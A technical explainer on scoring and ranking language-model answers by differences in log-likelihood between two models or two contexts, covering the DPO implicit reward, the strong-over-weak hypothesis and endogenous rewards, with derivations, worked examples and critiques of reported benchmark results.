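# Ranking language model answers by likelihood contrasts, without training a reward model

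## What it means to rank answers by a difference in likelihood

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. It can do this for any text, including an answer that a person or a different model wrote, so it can score answers as well as generate them. An answer's probability alone is a poor guide to its quality, because a vague stock reply is often more probable than a good specific one. A *contrast score* is meant to correct for this. It is the difference between the same answer's probabilities under two different models, or under one model in two different contexts. Ranking answers by this difference replaces the usual method of ranking them with a *trained reward model*, a separate model that developers fit to people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

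### The log-probability of an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Take a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₘ. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, start from this product. Since multiplying many small numbers is awkward, the usual practice is to add up logarithms instead:

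log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token of probability 0.5 adds −0.69 to an answer's log-likelihood, and a token of probability 0.01 adds −4.6. One unlikely token can therefore lower the total more than six tokens of probability 0.5. Because no term is positive, longer answers tend to have lower totals. A common correction, *length normalization*, divides the total by the number of tokens.

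Scoring an answer takes less computation than writing one. A model must run once for each new token it writes, but a single run (a forward pass) over an existing answer yields the probabilities of all its tokens. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives a simple example. For each question, the experimenters took six ready-made replies, computed the length-normalized log-probability of each as the model's response, and counted the reply with the highest value as the model's choice. The scores are also repeatable. In discussing multiple-choice tests, Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sampling an answer adds randomness, whereas log-probabilities stay fixed apart from minor numerical differences.

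The meaning of a log-probability depends on how the model was trained. A *base model* has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in a large amount of mostly web text. An *SFT model* (for supervised fine-tuning) has also been trained on example answers to instructions. A *preference-tuned model* has then learned from comparisons between answers, which make the chosen kind of answer more probable relative to the rejected kind. Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives the name and then continues with fragments about Jeb Bush, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops. Each text would probably score higher under the model that wrote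 it than under the other. A high log-probability under a base model means roughly that the text is typical of the web, and under a preference-tuned model that it is typical of a polished assistant, but in neither case does it mean that the text is correct.

### Why answers need ranking

A model that samples its answers will give answers of varying quality to the same prompt, and several procedures depend on telling the better ones from the worse. The simplest, *best-of-N*, samples N answers, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. It leaves the model unchanged and uses extra computation when the model is used. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products.

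Developers also rank answers to make training data. In *Dr. SoW*, a study of contrast scores, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 answers to each prompt from the model they wanted to improve. They labelled the top-scoring answer as preferred and drew the dispreferred one at random from the rest, after a length filter to keep the two comparable. They then used these pairs for preference tuning. No person reviewed the pairs, so any systematic error in the score carried over into the training data.

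Reinforcement learning uses the score even more directly. In each round, the model writes answers, the answers are scored, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. This requires a better score than best-of-N does, because the size of the score sets the strength of the update and the model keeps moving towards whatever scores highly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups these uses in much the same way, under data selection, policy training and inference.

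The usual test of a score is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of labelled answer pairs in which the score ranks the preferred answer higher. Random guessing gets 50% on average. Xu and colleagues used the RewardBench benchmark, which has 2,850 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer that people have verified. The prompts cover four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The overall result is the average of the four category accuracies.

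### What a trained reward model does and costs

People find it hard to write down everything that makes an answer good, and harder to grade each quality separately. A trained reward model avoids the problem, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, by inferring an overall notion of goodness from preference data. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Suppose each answer has a hidden reward r. The probability that a judge chooses answer A over answer B is then

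P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. An answer with a reward higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one with a reward higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

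To fit such a model, developers usually take an SFT model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, r. They run both answers of a labelled pair through the model and adjust the weights to reduce −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a loss that shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. The trained model takes a prompt and a single answer and returns a score.

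Most of the expense comes from the comparisons. Lambert puts a single human preference label at about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He describes a contract of around $500,000 as one of the smaller ones. The vendor delivers batches over about six weeks while the buyer refines the instructions, and the early batches are the most likely to be discarded. A label from an AI judge costs less than one cent, but Xu and colleagues object that the licences of proprietary models generally prevent commercial use of such labels. They also point out that a reward model for a specialised domain normally needs new data and another round of training.

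### The contrast score

A contrast score replaces the fitted reward with a subtraction:

S(x, y) = log p₁(y | x) − log p₂(y | x)

Subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of a ratio, so the model or context that counts positively (p₁) is called the *numerator* and the one that counts negatively (p₂) is called the *denominator*. A score of zero means that both give the answer the same probability. A positive score means that the answer is more probable under the numerator.

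The formula can be derived from reinforcement learning theory, but computing it does not require the derivation, and the two models need not have the history that the derivation assumes. Cai and colleagues point out that any two language models define a reward of this kind, however their training differs and even if they differ in size or architecture. The full expression also contains a scale factor and a term that depends only on the prompt. Cai and colleagues drop both because neither affects the order of answers to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable, so an answer that scores +4 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores +2 on another.

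Any pair of models defines a reward, but not necessarily a useful one. The score favours whatever is more probable under the numerator than under the denominator, whether that is accuracy, politeness or the use of bullet points. Swapping the two models reverses every ranking. Xu and colleagues therefore specify a numerator that outperforms the denominator on every dimension of human preference. When their two models were about equally well aligned with human preferences, pairwise accuracy fell to roughly 50%.

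Contrasts come in two families. One compares two models in the same context. The best-known example is the *implicit reward*, which compares a preference-tuned model with its *reference model*, the model it was tuned from. The name comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that tunes a model on labelled comparisons without a separate reward model. Other contrasts compare a large model with a small one, or a model trained on desirable text with one trained on undesirable text. Contrastive decoding uses a large and a small model, and applies the subtraction while generating the text.

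The other family keeps one model and changes what stands in front of the answer:

S(x, y) = log p(y | x, c₁) − log p(y | x, c₂)

Here c₁ might be a list of principles and c₂ an empty context. Cai and colleagues also list a source document paired with no document, and an original instruction paired with a distorted one. With the model held fixed, the score measures how much changing the context raises or lowers the probability of the answer.

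Both families are now used to train large models. In on-policy distillation, as Lambert describes it, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model scores the same tokens. The feedback on each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. A variant uses one model in both roles and gives it a hint when it acts as teacher. On-policy distillation uses the same arithmetic as ranking, but to correct a model token by token rather than to rank finished answers.

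### A worked example

Suppose someone asks why their bread did not rise. One answer is "It depends on many factors." The other is "Your yeast probably died because the mixing water was too hot." If each word and full stop counts as one token, the first answer has 6 tokens and the second has 12. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Answer | Tokens | Strong model | Weak model | Contrast | Contrast per token |
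|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland | 6 | −6 | −5 | −1 | −0.17 |
| Specific | 12 | −9 | −13 | +4 | +0.33 |

The bland answer ranks higher by likelihood alone. The strong model gives it a log-likelihood of −6, compared with −9 for the specific answer, which makes it about 20 times as probable. The gap is even wider under the weak model. But the strong model assigns the specific answer about 55 times the probability that the weak model does, and assigns the bland answer only about a third of the weak model's probability. The specific answer therefore ranks higher by the difference in log-likelihood, both in total and per token.

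The subtraction works here because the specific answer is improbable under both models for many of the same reasons. It is longer, and there are dozens of ways to phrase the same diagnosis, so any one wording has a small share of the probability. These effects largely cancel, leaving the part on which the models differ.

Length normalization alone would also have ranked the specific answer first in this case, since its −9 over 12 tokens averages −0.75 per token, while the bland answer's −6 over 6 tokens averages −1. But a bland answer of 12 tokens with the same totals of −6 and −5 would average −0.5 per token under the strong model and rank first again, while its contrast would still be −1, against +4 for the specific answer. Length also affects contrasts, because a small advantage on every token adds up over a long answer.

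### What "training-free" means

Xu and colleagues call their method "data-free and training-free", which is accurate in the narrow sense that nobody collects comparisons for the task at hand or fits a reward model to them. The models in the subtraction have already had extensive training, sometimes on human preferences. In the main experiments, the numerator was Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO, which had learned from labelled comparisons, and the denominator was OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an SFT model. The contrast therefore reuses what the numerator learned from those earlier comparisons. They also tried an SFT model over a base model, neither of them preference-tuned, and this pair ranked answers less well.

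Choosing the pair of models also requires outside information. Xu and colleagues used ArenaHard, a benchmark that tracks human ratings of chat models, to decide which model was stronger. The method still avoids new labels and new fitting, but it depends on suitable models already being available. A contrast between two contexts depends less on a ready-made pair because the user can write the criterion into the prompt, although the model must still have learned enough to respond to it.

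### What it takes to compute one

The first requirement is that the user can submit a prompt and a finished answer to both models and read back the log-probability of each token. This is possible with models whose weights can be downloaded, but not with a service that returns only generated text. The prompt must be in the format each model expects, and only the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens are summed.

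The two models should normally share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Lambert notes that distillation often requires this because feedback is given for each token. Without a shared tokenizer, one could still score a whole answer by summing each model's log-probabilities over its own tokens and subtracting the totals, but there would be no common token count to divide by and no way to attribute the score to individual tokens. Models from the same family usually share a tokenizer. Xu and colleagues also recommend staying within a family because unrelated models differ in many ways besides quality, and those differences would affect the score.

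Ranking by a difference in likelihood takes two scoring passes per answer, while the usual kind of trained reward model needs one. Ranking 32 candidates takes 64 passes, none of which generates text. If the numerator's model also wrote the candidates in the same context, the software may already have stored its log-probabilities, so only the denominator's pass remains. Comparing two models requires holding both in memory or running them one after the other. Comparing two contexts requires only one set of weights, but still takes two passes because changing the context can change the probability of every token in the answer.

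## Why a likelihood ratio can stand in for a reward

Two arguments support using the difference between two log-probabilities as a measure of an answer's quality, though each holds only for certain pairs of probabilities. The main one comes from the theory of preference tuning. When a developer tunes a model towards a reward and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point, the ratio of the ideal tuned model's probabilities to the original model's encodes the reward. The second argument uses Bayes' rule to treat this difference as a change in the odds that an answer succeeds.

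### From a reward to a tuned model and back

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning on human preferences. A model p should earn a high average reward r(x, y) for its answers without moving far from a reference model p₂:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₂)

E is the average over answers sampled from p. The KL divergence measures how far apart p and p₂ are. It is the average of log p(y | x) − log p₂(y | x) over the same answers, or the average contrast score of the model's own output. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

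Because both terms average over the same answers, they combine into a single average of r − β log(p/p₂). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimizing the average of log(p/p₂) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), that is the average of

log [ p(y | x) / ( p₂(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

The product below the line does not generally add up to 1 over all possible answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), makes it one:

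p₁(y | x) = p₂(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is now KL(p ‖ p₁) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on p, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore p₁, whose probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Earlier researchers already knew this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round, taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

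r(x, y) = β log [ p₁(y | x) / p₂(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The first term is β times the contrast score. The second term is infeasible to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only that difference. DPO therefore uses β times the contrast score in the loss in place of a trained reward model's output. Each update takes a larger step when the current scores put the pair in the wrong order.

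Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward can be written as the scaled log-ratio between some model and the reference, plus a constant for each prompt, provided the reference gives every answer a probability above zero. For a given reference, that log-ratio is unique.

### Three answers with numbers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) gives 0.500, 0.815 and 1.478. Dividing each product by their sum, Z = 2.793, gives the tuned probabilities.

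| Answer | Reward | Reference | Tuned | log(tuned/reference) | Other model | log(tuned/other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.03 | 0.1 | +0.58 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.292 | −0.03 | 0.2 | +0.38 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.529 | +0.97 | 0.7 | −0.28 |

The log-ratios against the reference are 1 apart, as the rewards are. Each log-ratio is lower than its reward by log Z, or 1.03, so a negative log-ratio does not imply a negative reward. This offset also depends on how good the reference was. If the reference had given the same three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, log Z would have been 1.55, and answer C would have had a log-ratio of only +0.45 for the same reward of 2.

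The tuned model's probabilities rank the answers correctly here, but this is not guaranteed. With β = 2, which keeps the tuned model closer to the reference, the probabilities become 0.325, 0.322 and 0.353. Answer A is now slightly more probable than B despite its lower reward, because it was much more probable under the reference model. The log-ratios, −0.43, +0.07 and +0.57, still rank the answers correctly, and doubling them recovers the reward gaps of 1.

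Because the score depends on the likelihood ratio, a model can rank answers that it would almost never write. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved this for tasks with correct and incorrect answers. Suppose the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly and β = 1. A tuned model can then score every correct answer at least 2 points above every incorrect one while its own chance of answering correctly is at most about 7 in a billion.

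They tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is believed to be much harder than checking one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of valid and invalid cycles. Its implicit reward was higher for the valid cycle in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a trained reward model built on the same model, but the trained Pythia-1B generated no valid cycles.

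### What a different denominator adds

The ratio recovered the reward in the example because its denominator was the model from which tuning started. Suppose a user instead uses a different model in the denominator, one that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The last column of the table shows the new scores. Answer A now ranks first and C last, the reverse of their order by reward, although the tuned model has not changed.

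The reversal follows from an identity that holds for any three positive numbers:

log(a/c) = log(a/b) + log(b/c)

If the tuned probability is compared with the substitute's probability instead of the reference's, the new score is the old one plus the contrast between the reference and the substitute. This extra term is +1.61 for answer A, +0.41 for B and −1.25 for C. It favours A over C by 2.86, which outweighs the reward gap of 2.

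Every difference between b and c affects the score, including unwanted ones. If c is a cruder model than b, the extra term may itself favour better answers. If c was trained on different text, the term will also reflect differences in formatting, vocabulary or typical length.

Using the wrong denominator does more harm when tuning has moved the model only a little. Dividing the rewards by a smaller β makes the reward part of the log-ratio larger but doesn't change the extra term. At β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, C would lead A by 20 rather than 2 under the ideal tuned model, and the substitution above would not change the order.

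### The odds of success

Bayes' rule leads to a log-ratio without any tuning. Suppose that a checker marks each finished answer as a success or a failure, and stop partway through an answer. Let q₁(v) be the probability that the next token is v among continuations that go on to succeed, and q₀(v) the same probability among those that go on to fail. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, give the standard identity:

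log [ q₁(v) / q₀(v) ] = log-odds of success after v − log-odds of success before v

The log-odds of an event with probability P are log(P/(1 − P)). An example shows why the log-ratio, log(q₁(v)/q₀(v)), equals the change in the log-odds of success when token v comes next. Suppose 40 of 100 continuations succeed and 60 fail. Token v comes next in 20 of the successes and 10 of the failures, so q₁(v) is 20/40, q₀(v) is 10/60, and their ratio is 3. The odds of success are 40 to 60 before v and 20 to 10 among the 30 continuations that begin with v, which is three times as high. The log-ratio and the change in log-odds are therefore both log 3, or about 1.10.

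When the changes in log-odds are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel, because the odds after one token are the odds before the next. The sum is therefore the log-odds of success given the finished answer, minus the log-odds given the prompt alone. The prompt term is the same for every answer to that prompt, just as log Z(x) was. Each token must be possible in both groups. If a token guarantees success, q₀(v) is zero and the score is infinite.

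A related ratio divides q₁(v) by the model's usual probability for v. Li, Hong and Lan (2026) show in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* that this ratio equals the factor by which v multiplies the chance of success. In the example, v has a probability of 0.5 among successes and 0.3 overall, so the ratio is 5/3, and v raises the chance of success by that factor, from 0.40 to 0.67.

This would justify scoring each token by comparing a "good" context with a "bad" one if the contexts made the model reproduce q₁ and q₀. Those must be the true token distributions given success and given failure, both taken from one joint distribution over tokens and outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that free-form texts labelled helpful and unhelpful need not produce such a pair. The texts may also differ in length, formatting, or which numbers they reveal. In their experiment, an AI judge wrote helpful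 hints that hid selected values and misleading hints that stated wrong ones. On competition mathematics, the resulting score separated correct from incorrect solutions no better than chance.

Giving the model the correct final answer does not produce q₁ either. Li, Hong and Lan explain that to match q₁, the model would have to know how each possible next token changes its own chance of success at every point in the solution. The final answer specifies only where the solution should end. It also contains little information. An answer with about 1,000 possible values can supply at most log 1,000, or 6.9 units on the log-probability scale, which averages less than 0.014 per token over a 500-token solution.

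A successful solution sampled from the scoring model is an exact sample from that model's distribution conditioned on success. Li, Hong and Lan therefore put one such solution in the model's context. This only approximates conditioning on success, and they treat the quality of the approximation as an empirical question.

### A reward from one model

Both arguments so far rely on comparing two distributions. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed extracting a reward from a single distribution, with no tuning and no second context. They call it the endogenous reward.

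A language model computes a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to get probabilities. Li and colleagues interpret the logit as a soft Q-function, which in reinforcement learning is the value of taking an action and then continuing well, with a bonus for keeping choices varied. They justify this with a method from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. The method finds the Q-function that makes the expert's choices most likely, and next-token training already finds logits that make the training text most likely.

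Write Q(s, v) for the logit of token v after text s, and s′ for the text with v added. With a positive constant α, the value of a text and the reward for a token are

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, v)/α), summing over all tokens v

r(s, v) = Q(s, v) − V(s′)

The reward for a token is thus the model's expected return from choosing it, minus its expected return from the position that follows. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) had derived token rewards from logits in the same way.

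Adding these rewards over a whole answer undoes most of the construction. Because Q(s, v) = α log p(v | s) + V(s), each token's reward equals α log p(v | s) + V(s) − V(s′). Each V(s′) cancels against the V(s) of the next token, and V is zero at the end, so the total is

α log p(y | x) + V(x)

Because V(x) depends only on the prompt, the summed endogenous reward ranks answers exactly as their log-likelihood does. Li and colleagues give this equation. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had reached it a few months earlier in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences*, and then applied length normalization. In the bread example, the plain sum would rank the bland answer first.

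Log-likelihood can be seen as a contrast score whose denominator gives every token the same probability. If all answers have the same length, as Li and colleagues assume in their analysis, this denominator subtracts the same amount from each score, so it does not remove the advantage of common phrasing. Subtracting a real model's log-likelihood is meant to remove that advantage.

Li and colleagues justify this ranking by assuming that the training text comes from an expert who is optimal for the true reward, apart from a preference for variety. Such an expert writes better answers exponentially more often, so a more likely answer is by definition a better one. Their first theorem bounds the error when a model only approximates the expert. For any two answers, the preference probabilities implied by the true and extracted rewards differ by at most αHε/2, where H is the answer length and ε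 is the largest error in any token's log-probability. With α = 1 and 500 tokens, the bound is below 1, and so informative, only if ε is below 0.004 for every token in every context. Web text hardly fits the assumption, and few models would approximate an expert that closely.

The benchmark results are better than one would expect from the theory. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models on pairs of answers, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading trained reward model. Asking the same Qwen model whether an answer was good, and using the probability of "yes" as the score, gave 64.6%. The endogenous reward was strongest on chat, at 84.7% against 69.5% for the Skywork model. It scored lower than the Skywork model on mathematics, code and safety, and got 49.4% on the benchmark's hard comparisons, about the same as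 guessing.

Li and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Their second theorem gives a reason to expect gains from such training, because errors grow linearly with answer length rather than quadratically. But a policy that maximized the plain sum would always give the model's most probable answer, so some of the improvement may come from the model giving that answer more often.

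The reported scores, however, use a weighted sum rather than the plain one. The formula, given in an appendix, multiplies each token's reward by a weight that shrinks as the answer goes on. For RM-Bench, the weight falls by 7% per token until it reaches 0.03 and then stays there, so the first 49 tokens of a 500-token answer carry about half of the total weight. On another benchmark, the weight falls by 5% per token with no minimum.

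With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, and the score depends on a constant offset in the logits that next-token training does not determine. Adding 10 to every logit at one point in an answer changes no probability, but it raises V there by 10. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* notes that a shift of this kind changes the token rewards. Here, the previous token's reward falls by 10 and the next token's rises by 10. These changes cancel in a plain sum, but with weights of 1 and 0.95 the total falls by 0.5. The 70.2% is therefore evidence that this weighted score worked with this Qwen model, but the theorem does not explain it because the theorem concerns the plain sum.

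### Where ready-made pairs depart from the theory

If a fair coin toss determines which of two models, or which of two contexts, produces an answer, then by Bayes' rule every contrast score is the log-odds that the answer came from the model or context in the numerator. A score of +4 means odds of about 55 to 1. The score is therefore an exact measure of origin, but it measures quality only if the numerator's answers differ from the denominator's by being better.

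The tuning argument supplies that link when a developer made the numerator model by training the denominator model on a reward that people care about. Two downloaded models may have no such history. If a large and a small model were both trained only to predict text, neither was optimized for a preference reward. We can still define a reward as their log-ratio, and the large model will be optimal for it, but only because we chose the reward that way. In the three-answer example, with the substitute as its reference, the same tuned model is exactly optimal for rewards of +0.58, +0.38 and −0.28, which rank the answers in the opposite order.

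Even a genuine tuned pair doesn't fully meet the derivation's assumptions. The derivation assumes that the model's distribution can be set separately for each prompt. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so an update for one changes others, and developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. Many released models have also gone through several stages of training. By the chain identity, the log-ratio between such a model and its base version is the sum of the log-ratios from every stage, including supervised training on example answers, where the goal was imitation.

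The condition that the reference gives every answer some probability is easier to meet, because softmax never outputs an exact zero. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under one model and 10⁻⁴⁴ under the other scores +9.2, even though both models may have learned little about such unlikely text.

Contrasts between prompts do not come from tuning. A model told to "be helpful" has not been optimized for helpfulness with the unprompted model as its reference, so its log-ratio need not follow a helpfulness reward. Nguyen and colleagues identify a further problem with scoring each answer using a hint written for it. Even if the hinted model were optimal for a reward, the normalizing constant Z would depend on the hint as well as the prompt, so it would no longer cancel between answers. If log Z were 1.03 with the first answer's hint and 1.55 with the second's, the first answer would gain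 0.52 over the second for reasons unrelated to its reward.

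## Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

The tuning argument applies most directly to a DPO model and the reference model it started from. Once training ends, the developer has both models and can use the contrast between them to score answers that no annotator has seen. Researchers first used this contrast to label new training data. Later work paired strong models with weak ones without requiring them to share a training history, which worked well for some pairs and badly for others.

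### Reusing a DPO model's own reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from two chat models, Zephyr-7B-beta and a version of Llama-3-8B. Each had already gone through one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of labelled comparisons. Every further round had four steps:

1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current model.
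2. Score each answer by its implicit reward, with the current model in the numerator and the previous round's model in the denominator.
3. Label the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred.
4. Run DPO on these pairs, with the current model as the new reference.

No new information about people's preferences enters after the first round, so the reason for the gain is not obvious. Chen and colleagues attribute much of it to using answers sampled from the current model. DPO can reduce its loss on a fixed pair just by making that one rejected answer less likely, so a bad answer that the model often gives can keep its high probability if it never appears in the data. Sampling from the current model brings such answers into the training pairs.

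Without a correction, the procedure favoured long answers. In the first round, the preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the dispreferred ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for every character:

score = β · [log p₁(y | x) − log p₂(y | x)] − α · (length of y)

They searched for the α at which preferred and dispreferred answers had about the same average length. At α = 0.023, the average difference fell to −21 characters. The search requires no labels, but it assumes that better answers are not longer on average, which was roughly true of UltraFeedback.

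Most of the first-round gain depended on this penalty. The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias towards longer answers. Zephyr started at 12.7%. One round of training raised this to 13.3% when the labels were made without the penalty, and to 18.9% when they included it. Doubling the penalty gave only 14.4%, and the answers shrank to less than half the length.

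Chen and colleagues also mixed some of the original UltraFeedback pairs into each round, because a model that learns only from its own reward may reinforce its own mistakes. The best share of original pairs was half for Zephyr and a tenth for the Llama model. With both refinements, two rounds took Zephyr from 12.7% to 20.7% and the Llama model from 18.2% to 27.6%. For comparison, Chen and colleagues had each model grade its own answers from 0 to 5 and trained it on those grades. After two rounds, the models reached 14.1% and 21.8%. A third round with the implicit reward lost most of the gains, and the models fell to 14.0% and 20.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts contributed to the decline.

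They also checked the labels directly against GPT-4o's preferences on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of them. A reward model trained from the same SFT model on the same comparisons agreed on 62.4%, and another, trained on 555,000 comparisons, on 65.6%. But the pairs came from the first round's training set, where each pair held the answers that the length-corrected implicit reward had ranked first and last out of 16. This selection favours the implicit reward because it leaves out pairs with similar scores under that reward, on which it would be least reliable. Some of the pairs that remained may still have had similar scores under the trained models. With 500 pairs, each percentage also has a margin of error of about 4 points.

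The implicit reward was less useful as a direct training signal. When Chen and colleagues used it in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, Zephyr's length-controlled win rate rose only to 13.3%, and its raw win rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. They used recommended settings without further tuning.

### The strong-over-weak rule

In *Dr. SoW*, Xu and colleagues tested whether the reference model is the best denominator. They compared five models in each of two families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B: the base model, the SFT model, the first DPO model, and the models from Chen and colleagues' next two rounds. On RewardBench, the base model was consistently a better denominator than a model's immediate predecessor, which should have worked best if the implicit reward were the best available contrast.

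This finding is consistent with the theory of tuning, whose derivation concerns the reward that a given round of training optimized. In the last two rounds, the labels came largely from the previous round's contrast, with a length penalty. Xu and colleagues describe them as labels from an external reward function, but Chen and colleagues did not make these models that way. By the chain identity, the contrast between the final model and the base model is the sum of the contrasts from all four training steps, including the first DPO round, which used UltraFeedback's labelled comparisons. The chain identity alone does not explain why the base model was also a better denominator for the first DPO model.

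Xu and colleagues concluded more broadly that a contrast ranks answers better the further the numerator model is ahead of the denominator model in alignment with human preferences. They call this the "Strong-over-Weak Hypothesis". They measured the gap in alignment as the difference between the two models' scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 demanding, mostly technical prompts. A judge model scores the answers by comparing them with those of a reference model. Across 221 model pairs, this gap correlated strongly with the contrast's score on RewardBench, their measure of how well it ranks answers.

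The pairs included models trained with many preference-tuning methods besides DPO. *CDR* (Xu, Xu et al., 2024), an earlier version of the same study, notes that five of these methods (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO, ORPO and SimPO) have no reference model in their training objective. The DPO derivation therefore does not apply to them. Yet nearly every preference-tuned model gave a useful score as the numerator when the denominator was a base or SFT model. A likely reason is that all these methods make chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The contrast with an earlier model can then favor the better answer even if its size has no exact meaning.

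The correlation is weaker evidence than a correlation across 221 independent pairs would be. Xu and colleagues list 10 Llama models and 11 Mistral models, so the total appears to be 10² + 11², which counts every model paired with itself and every other pair in both orders. A model paired with itself cannot rank anything, and reversing a pair that scores 70% gives a score of 30%. That leaves 100 different contrasts among 21 models.

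Counting each pair in both orders also creates a correlation between gap and score. Suppose every pair with the stronger model in the numerator scored 70%, however wide the gap. The reversed pairs would all score 30% and have negative gaps, so a plot of all the points would still slope upwards. The full set of pairs therefore shows that the stronger model usually belongs in the numerator, but not whether a wide gap is better than a moderate one. Testing that would require a separate correlation for the pairs with the stronger model in the numerator, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

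ArenaHard is also an imprecise measure of the gap. Xu and colleagues list the same Mistral SFT model with a score of 6.2 in one table and 1.3 in another, although the whole family in the second table spans only 16.6 points. Both base models score 0, largely because a model that only continues text is bad at chatting. But a model used as the denominator only has to assign probabilities to existing answers, which ArenaHard does not test.

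The clearest exception to the trend was contrasts that used Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although it had the highest ArenaHard score in its family, 22.3. Xu and colleagues suggest that its score came from more intensive supervised training rather than from closer alignment with human preferences. Its separate training history may also have mattered. Most of the other Llama models in the comparison started from the same public SFT model, while Meta used its own data and methods, so a contrast between Meta's model and any of the others includes every difference between the two training programmes. The exception matters in practice because many users would try an official instruct model first as the numerator.

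They advise putting a base or SFT model in the denominator and a model from the same family with a high ArenaHard or AlpacaEval score in the numerator. If the denominator is an SFT model, they suggest a numerator that was preference-tuned from it. Both models in each of the 221 pairs came from the same family, so the experiments did not test whether contrasts across families do worse.

### A weaker denominator that did worse

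Under the rule, replacing an SFT denominator with a base model should help, because it widens the gap. For the pair that Xu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the replacement lowered accuracy. The table gives RewardBench accuracies for three models from one line of development: Mistral-7B-v0.1 (base), OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B (SFT) and Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO (DPO). The last row gives the result when they prompted the DPO model to judge the answers instead.

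| Score | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO over SFT | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| DPO over base | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| SFT over base | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| DPO model as judge | 53.0 | 49.5 | 48.3 | 52.1 | 50.0 |

Switching the denominator from the SFT model to the base model lowered the overall score by about 5 points, and almost all of the loss was in safety. Over the other three categories, the two contrasts averaged nearly the same, 75.5% with the SFT denominator and 75.8% with the base denominator. On hard chat, the base denominator scored 5 points higher.

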